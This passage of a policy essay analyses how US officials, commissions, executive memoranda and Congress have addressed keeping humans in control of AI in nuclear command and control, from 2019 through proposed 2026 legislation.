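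Richard also said in the webinar that he had to be able to achieve everything the president had directed even after completely losing one of the three parts of the US nuclear force (land-based missiles, submarines and bombers), though with less flexibility. This makes the earlier claim easier to believe, because a president who let an attack on the missile silos land would still have enough forces left to carry out those directions.

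Richard's own account shows a weakness in this argument. The bombers are not on alert day to day, and making them ready takes time and a presidential order. A surprise attack on the silos and the bomber bases could therefore destroy two of the three forces, but the standard he described covers the loss of only one. Richard considered such an attack very unlikely. He was more concerned about a limited use of nuclear weapons that grew out of a conventional war, when the bombers would probably be ready and the president would probably have longer to think. Waiting also works only if the command system survives the attack and can still send the order.

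Richard still wanted the president to be *able* to decide quickly, because an adversary who knows this will take it into account. Software that sorted the warning data faster would help with that and leave the president free to wait, whereas a system that launched by itself would remove the option of waiting.

Richard's remarks on safety also weigh against an automated response, though it would be a stretch to call them a statement about AI. He was answering a question about accidental war and the president's sole authority, and he disliked the phrase "hair-trigger alert". He said that a car has two interlocks, a fob and a button, and does not start itself and drive around, while the nuclear forces have scores of "technical, procedural, and personnel interlocks". A personnel interlock is a person who has to act before anything else can happen, so an automated response would have to remove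 some of them.

He declined to take a side on who should have that authority. He told the Brookings Institution audience that he could design a command system for any form of civilian oversight the nation wanted, but insisted that the military must never be in doubt about who can give the order. In January he had called it a political question and said he recommended no changes. This may partly explain his silence on AI, since a commander who thinks civilians should settle who decides on a launch has good reason not to announce his own rule about machines.

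### Isolation, diversity and the joint network

Richard called his approach to cyberattack "constructive paranoia". He was confident in NC3 because it is relatively isolated from other networks and its parts are very diverse, so an attacker might affect a piece of it but not the whole. When hackers got into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, he told the Defense Writers Group that NC3 had needed only a handful of actions on a handful of systems.

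Machine learning could weaken both protections, although Richard did not say so. Programs that learn need data, often from many networks, which makes isolation harder. And if one contractor's model went into forty systems, a flaw or a poisoned data set would affect all forty. The age of the existing systems was also a barrier. Richard compared some of the retrofitting to putting an engine computer on a 1973 Chevelle, where "there's just nothing to hook it to". Modernization would remove that obstacle for AI and other new technology.

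One aim of the first increment was to be able to "dynamically reconfigure" command and control. He did not define the phrase, but it presumably means switching to other routes and command posts as an enemy destroys or jams the original ones. The officers who discussed AI in NC3 at the 2025 Air & Space Forces Association symposium wanted to use it for a very similar purpose. Older software can also reroute messages by fixed rules, so the aim by itself doesn't show that STRATCOM had AI in mind.

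AI was most likely to enter nuclear command through the Pentagon's plan for joint all-domain command and control, which the JAIC was working on. In July 2020 a reporter asked Richard how his closed, highly classified networks would fit with the plan. He expected a high degree of integration, but "[n]ot 100 percent", because the consequences of failure in NC3 were so great that it needed some capabilities of its own. In U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies Web Series* (2020), he compared this with the Navy, in which most ships do many jobs but fourteen submarines do only nuclear deterrence.

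Shanahan had also reasoned from the consequences of failure, but Richard's position was less restrictive. Instead of keeping AI out of all of nuclear command, as Shanahan did, Richard reserved a core and let the rest overlap with systems into which others were building AI. How restrictive his position was depends on what belongs to that core, which he did not describe beyond the comparison.

In the same interview he described a new daily estimate of the risk that deterrence would fail. His staff combined reports from other commands with their best attempt to reason as an adversary would, and he admitted that they were applying an analytic process to something "fundamentally subjective". He did not say that any AI was involved, but a staff might well want to use AI for this sort of task. The estimate would reach the secretary of defense without passing through a warning center or anything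 else that looks like a launch system.

### After Shanahan at the JAIC

Nand Mulchandani ran the JAIC for several months after Shanahan retired in 2020, and Lt. Gen. Michael Groen of the Marine Corps then became its director. On 9 April 2021, Groen held a Pentagon news conference on AI with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Work began with China's threat to American technical predominance (Rev, *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). It remains unclear what Groen and Mulchandani thought about AI in nuclear command. Shanahan had presented his exception for nuclear command as a personal view, so there is no reason to assume that they shared it.

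### How far Hyten and Shanahan disagreed

Neither man cited a policy on AI in nuclear command, so they can't have been following different ones. They were answering different questions. The reporter asked Hyten how AI would affect a system he had to replace, while Shanahan was reacting, at least in part, to a proposal for a machine that would launch a retaliatory strike. Hyten would surely have rejected that machine too, because it had no human at the critical points.

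Shanahan and Hyten also had different responsibilities. Shanahan had no nuclear projects at stake when he called nuclear command the "one area where I pause". Hyten was responsible for hundreds of aging systems and had asked for a faster, more adaptable replacement. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command would have limited what his own engineers could build, possibly for decades.

Hyten and Shanahan still differed in what they wanted before they would accept AI. Hyten wanted a person to check it, which a commander can arrange by assigning someone. Shanahan wanted proof that the software worked and was worth the risk, which might take many years. A program that sorted satellite data for a human analyst could have gone into service in 2018 under Hyten's condition, but would have had to wait under Shanahan's. Hyten's condition is easier to apply, though it depends heavily on how good the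 checker is. Shanahan's guards against bad software but offers little protection when people stop questioning software that works well.

By 2025, Shanahan was describing a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a launch. That is narrower than what Hyten had asked for, because it leaves out the people at the radars. STRATCOM stayed close to Hyten's position. In 2024 its commander, Gen. Anthony Cotton, said that AI would enhance decision-making but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

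## The 2021 call for an official declaration and the written policy that followed

Hyten and Shanahan gave their views without citing any written policy on AI in nuclear command. In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, called on the United States to affirm publicly its existing policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The recommendation appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's final report. The commission wanted the affirmation included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the document in which an administration sets out its nuclear policy. It also wanted the United States to press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states for similar statements.

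Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive and chairman of Google, chaired the commission, according to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense who appeared with Groen at the Pentagon that April, was vice chairman. The commission only advised the government, so its recommendation would have no effect until an official acted on it.

The commission otherwise favored military AI. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could keep such weapons safe and lawful. Its recommendations on these weapons reserved only the decision to authorize nuclear use for people. Shanahan had similarly made nuclear command his one exception eighteen months earlier.

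### Authorization, and little else

The commission's exception was much smaller than Shanahan's, covering only one act within nuclear command and control. The commission wrote in a footnote that AI should assist with early warning, launch detection and the merging of data from several sensors. For example, if a single satellite registered a hot plume over Siberia, a program could immediately check whether other satellites and radars had detected the same object and, if none had, flag a probable false alarm before anyone woke the president. The commission hoped that such software would eliminate false detections, so it saw AI in the warning system as a protection against mistaken war. Hyten had said only that AI could play an important part, with people at the critical points, a condition that the recommendation does not include.

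The wording also leaves out everything that happens after the president authorizes a strike. A system that sent the order and fired the missiles by itself would still satisfy the wording, because a missile crew carries out a decision rather than making one.

It is less certain whether the wording excludes the dead-hand proposal of August 2019, in which the president would choose the responses in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin could argue that a human had authorized every launch in advance. The commission wrote that humans, not an AI-enabled or autonomous system, must make these decisions. This suggests it would have disagreed, but it did not specify when the human has to decide. To exclude the proposal clearly, a declaration would have to require the president to approve the particular launch.

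### Why declare a policy that already existed

The commission found the existing policy in a 2020 Pentagon handbook, under which a decision to use nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President of the United States". This wording excludes a machine only by implication. A foreign government that had seen the dead-hand article on an Air Force website might reasonably have wanted something more explicit. The commission expected a declaration to reduce other countries' fear of an AI-enabled surprise attack, show that the United States would use military AI responsibly, and encourage equivalent pledges.

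The commission conceded that nobody could verify such pledges but thought they could still be stabilizing. It described the situation as "a classic prisoner's dilemma", in which countries have less incentive to build risky automated command systems as long as they are confident that others are not building them. That description better fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting *whatever* the other does, so confidence in the other's restraint makes no difference.

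An invented example shows why the difference matters. A country scores 3 if neither side automates its launch decision, 2 if only it does, 1 if both do, and 0 if only its rival does. It estimates the probability that its rival will hold back as *q*. Restraint is then worth 3*q* on average, and automation is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. The country should hold back whenever *q* is above one half, so a pledge that raised *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 would change its choice without any inspectors. If the scores of 3 and 2 were swapped, the game would be a true prisoner's dilemma. Automation would then be better by one point at every value of *q*, so the pledge would not change the country's choice.

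Whether a pledge would help depends on why the nuclear powers might automate nuclear command. A pledge could help if the motive is fear of a rival's automated system. It would do nothing about the motive Lowther and McGiffin gave, the speed of Russian and Chinese missiles. In a footnote, the commission acknowledged that leaders might also automate because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order, and admitted that a political agreement was unlikely to address this motive.

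The commission was more skeptical of promises about conventional weapons. Arms Control Today's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reported that it argued against a treaty banning autonomous weapons partly because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". The two positions are compatible because the United States had less to lose if Russia ignored a nuclear pledge. It would have given up only a system it had no announced plan to build, whereas a treaty that Russia ignored would leave it without weapons it wanted.

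### Informing and executing

The next Nuclear Posture Review came out in October 2022, under President Biden. In it, the Department of Defense committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The commission had named this document, and the commitment covered more than the commission had asked for. An officer who judges whether a satellite alert is real helps to inform the president, and a crew that fires a missile executes the order, so if those steps are critical, people have to be involved in both. Hyten had wanted people involved at much the same points. The review also has the same weakness as his remark, since officials decide which steps count as "critical". The sentence does not mention AI, although the commission had wanted the declaration to do so.

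France, the United Kingdom and the United States made almost the same commitment in a United Nations working paper that year, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. Shanahan quotes their promise to maintain "human control and involvement" in the actions critical to informing and executing such decisions, and notes that they did not mention AI either. The omission may not do much harm, because a promise of human control covers any kind of automation, including older systems like Perimeter, and officials don't have to decide which software counts as AI. However, "control and involvement" is looser than "in the loop", because it arguably covers someone who watches an automatic system and can stop it.

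The State Department then put the same words into its first draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding set of practices that it invited other countries to endorse in 2023. Shanahan points out that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. He does not explain why the sentence was dropped, but one possible reason is that most of the countries the department hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons and so had little use for it. By the end of 2023, the United States had endorsed the final declaration and a separate nuclear text that did not mention AI.

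In October 2024, the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security, together with a governance framework that listed prohibited uses of AI. The framework prohibited using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. This restated the 2022 review's human-in-the-loop wording as a restriction on AI.

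A month later, on 16 November, Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is very close to what the commission had wanted from China three and a half years earlier, but narrower than the American documents, which also cover the information that reaches a leader and the execution of the order. Shanahan gives a broader account, in which the leaders agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch.

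By the time of a workshop in February 2025, four of the five major nuclear powers (France, Britain, the United States and China, but not Russia) had made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Participants noted that the four had no shared understanding of what human control means in practice. For example, China could regard a president who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds as in control, while France might not, and both views would be consistent with the countries' statements.

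### Section 1638

Congress added its own statement in December 2024, in the annual law that sets defense policy. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text. It is now US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and Congress named three ways in which it might:

- through the functioning of the weapons themselves
- through the validation of messages from command authorities
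- by weakening the principle that people must take positive action to execute the president's decisions on nuclear use

"Positive human actions" means that a person must act before anything happens, which amounts to a human in the loop. The requirement applies to the execution of the president's decision, the stage the NSCAI had left out. Congress assumed that the president would make the decision and saw no need to rule out a machine making it. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the provision to the position Biden shared with China, but the two texts cover different steps.

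The table applies the wording of these texts to three imaginary cases.

| Text | A program sends the president a warning that nobody has checked | A program decides to launch | A program carries out the president's order without a crew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSCAI recommendation (2021) | Not covered | Excluded | Not covered |
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Excluded, if checking it is "critical" | Excluded | Excluded |
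| Three-power paper (2022) | Excluded, if checking it is "critical" | Excluded | Excluded, unless a person who can step in is enough |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | Not covered | Excluded | Not covered |
| Section 1638 (2024) | Not covered | Excluded by implication | Excluded |

Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft section 1638, called it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the law "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. That overstates a policy statement whose operative words are "should not". The section, as AGORA reproduces it, has no penalty or reporting requirement and doesn't define what counts as compromising a safeguard. Section 1638 is probably the first statute on the subject, but NSM-25's framework was two months older and far more direct.

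Encode also wrote that the policy allows AI in early warning. Congress was more cautious. In a nonbinding preamble, it described AI as an opportunity to strengthen the *security* of early warning networks and strategic communications, make planning more efficient, and model how warheads work. Using AI to secure a radar network by detecting intruders is different from, and less dangerous than, using it to decide whether the radar has seen a warhead. Congress neither endorsed nor prohibited the second use.

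The following year's defense act seems to have added little on AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes the notable nuclear provisions of the December 2025 law, which concern missiles, bombers and warheads. It lists none on AI, though an overview could have missed a minor one.

### Strategic Command's plans

STRATCOM was meanwhile preparing to use more AI. In 2024 its commander, Gen. Anthony Cotton, told an intelligence conference that the command was "exploring all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernize NC3, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He wanted AI to help staff handle large amounts of sensor data, automate data collection, and speed up sharing with allies. He said this would give leaders more "decision space."

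Cotton insisted that AI must never make the decisions, but he gave an unusual reason for human control. The military had to keep a human decision in the loop, he said, "to maximize the adoption of these capabilities". Shanahan had treated the human decision as a reason to limit the use of AI, whereas Cotton thought it made wider use acceptable. Cotton's position is workable as long as the human can really check what the software produces, and it becomes weaker with each task the software takes over.

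Cotton was aware of the risks that Shanahan would write about a year later. He asked for research on cascading effects between AI models, on unexpected behavior, and on AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly. In the same speech, he said that superior AI would allow "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Closer integration would create more ways for AI to influence nuclear decisions indirectly.

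He did not name a program, a date or a part of NC3 in this speech, as reported, or when he promised the Senate in March 2025 to speed up decision-making with AI. So although the direction of his plans is clear, their extent is very unclear.

### No rules for judging a proposal

The Federation of American Scientists held its workshop a month before Cotton's testimony, with 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. The federation concluded that there was "no existing government guidance to manage or constrain future AI/NC3 integration". NSM-25's framework had already prohibited removing the human from critical actions, but the federation was right about more ordinary decisions. If a contractor offered a program that classified missile launches, officials had no published standard for deciding how many false alarms to accept, what data to test it on, or whether an extra radar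 would do the job more safely.

The federation's own publications reflect the lack of a standard. The workshop summary lists early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI and puts planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier ones. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by a fellow, groups early warning with decision support among the uses with "significantly higher stakes". Much of the disagreement arises because the workshop discussed older, rule-based programs that merge data streams and are already in service, while the memo is mostly about generative AI, which can present false information as fact. A rule on "AI in early warning" would be too broad unless it specified the kind of program and who checks it.

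Workshop participants suggested that AI is less worrying when nobody is under time pressure and a human can validate the output. Maintenance forecasts meet both conditions, while software for the minutes after a missile warning meets neither, even though Cotton's "decision space" would be most valuable then. Some participants feared that AI would instead shorten the time for a decision, because quick analysis encourages quick choices. They also pointed out that leaders can gain time in other ways, including changes in nuclear doctrine. Richard had made a similar argument about force posture.

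The fellow's memo proposes that STRATCOM and several other agencies write a common framework for assessing risk. The framework would include tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulated attacks on the software and its users together. The memo also proposes adding the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which absorbed the JAIC, to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons.

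Workshop participants thought there was still time to write such rules, because much of NC3 was too old to run modern AI at all.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the 2024 framework and its rule against using AI to remove the human from nuclear decisions. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons.

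The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up AI adoption. Trump ordered agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment and bring in the most advanced commercial models without delay. He also required AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC was harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying the document only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

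None of this allows a machine to launch a nuclear weapon. A memorandum cannot repeal section 1638, and Trump did not claim the power to hand his own authority to software. He also promised to safeguard the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a "succession of individuals". A program is not an individual, so the definition gives some support to human control of nuclear use. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) probably refers to this, though its headline is far more specific than anything in the memorandum.

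The definition of "controllability" offers much less. It means being able to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop meets that standard, whereas the rescinded framework required a human *in* the loop for critical nuclear actions. Someone can correct an office program's mistake the next day, but no one can correct a mistaken missile launch, because US ballistic missiles cannot be recalled.

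Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. By the same deadline, 3 September 2026, the government was to issue a general policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex to the memorandum. Standard methods for testing such AI were due a month later. It is unclear whether the agencies met these deadlines. The annex could contain a rule on nuclear weapons, but a secret rule would not reassure other countries the way the NSCAI had wanted a public one to. The Pentagon has not published any guidance specifically on AI in NC3 that replaces the 2024 prohibition.

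The Pentagon was also making it harder for technology companies to impose their own limits. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed in January that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The department then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was not about nuclear weapons, but what the law prohibits matters a great deal if contracts permit any lawful use.

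### A ban that Congress has not passed

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill on 17 March 2026 that would turn the nuclear principle into a prohibition. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) describes three limits on the Pentagon. One bans using AI to launch nuclear weapons, and the others cover spying on Americans and killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization.

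Senator Elissa Slotkin's office begins its one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), by urging the armed forces to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". It then argues that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", and that only the commander in chief may decide to launch nuclear weapons. On the Naval Academy panel, Shanahan had asked for proof that the rewards of AI in critical systems outweighed the risks. Under Slotkin's reasoning, such proof would be irrelevant to the launch decision, because the president would have to make it even if a program could decide better.

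Senator Ed Markey and three House members, one of them a Republican, had sought a similar ban in 2023. In 2026, Slotkin said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* that she expected her bill to go into the base text of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, five days after Trump signed his memorandum. As Liang reports, the draft mostly follows a different bill, by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but it contains a nuclear ban, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would prohibit using AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

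The word "for" could be read two ways. The more natural reading is that AI may inform the decision but not make it. The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear *targeting* that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June, which supports that reading. Under the committee's text, a program could choose the targets and match weapons to them, provided that a human decided whether to fire. But if software ranks the president's options, an official could say that the military is using AI *for* the decision, and the ban would then cover much of the decision support Cotton wanted.

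The House Armed Services Committee's less detailed version requires the Pentagon to update its directive but gives the department more discretion over the contents. The full House narrowly passed its bill in July. Senate Democrats blocked their own chamber's version that month to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, so the nuclear ban stalled over a dispute unrelated to AI. On 17 November, after the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed negotiating and passing a joint text among Congress's remaining tasks and called its prospects uncertain.
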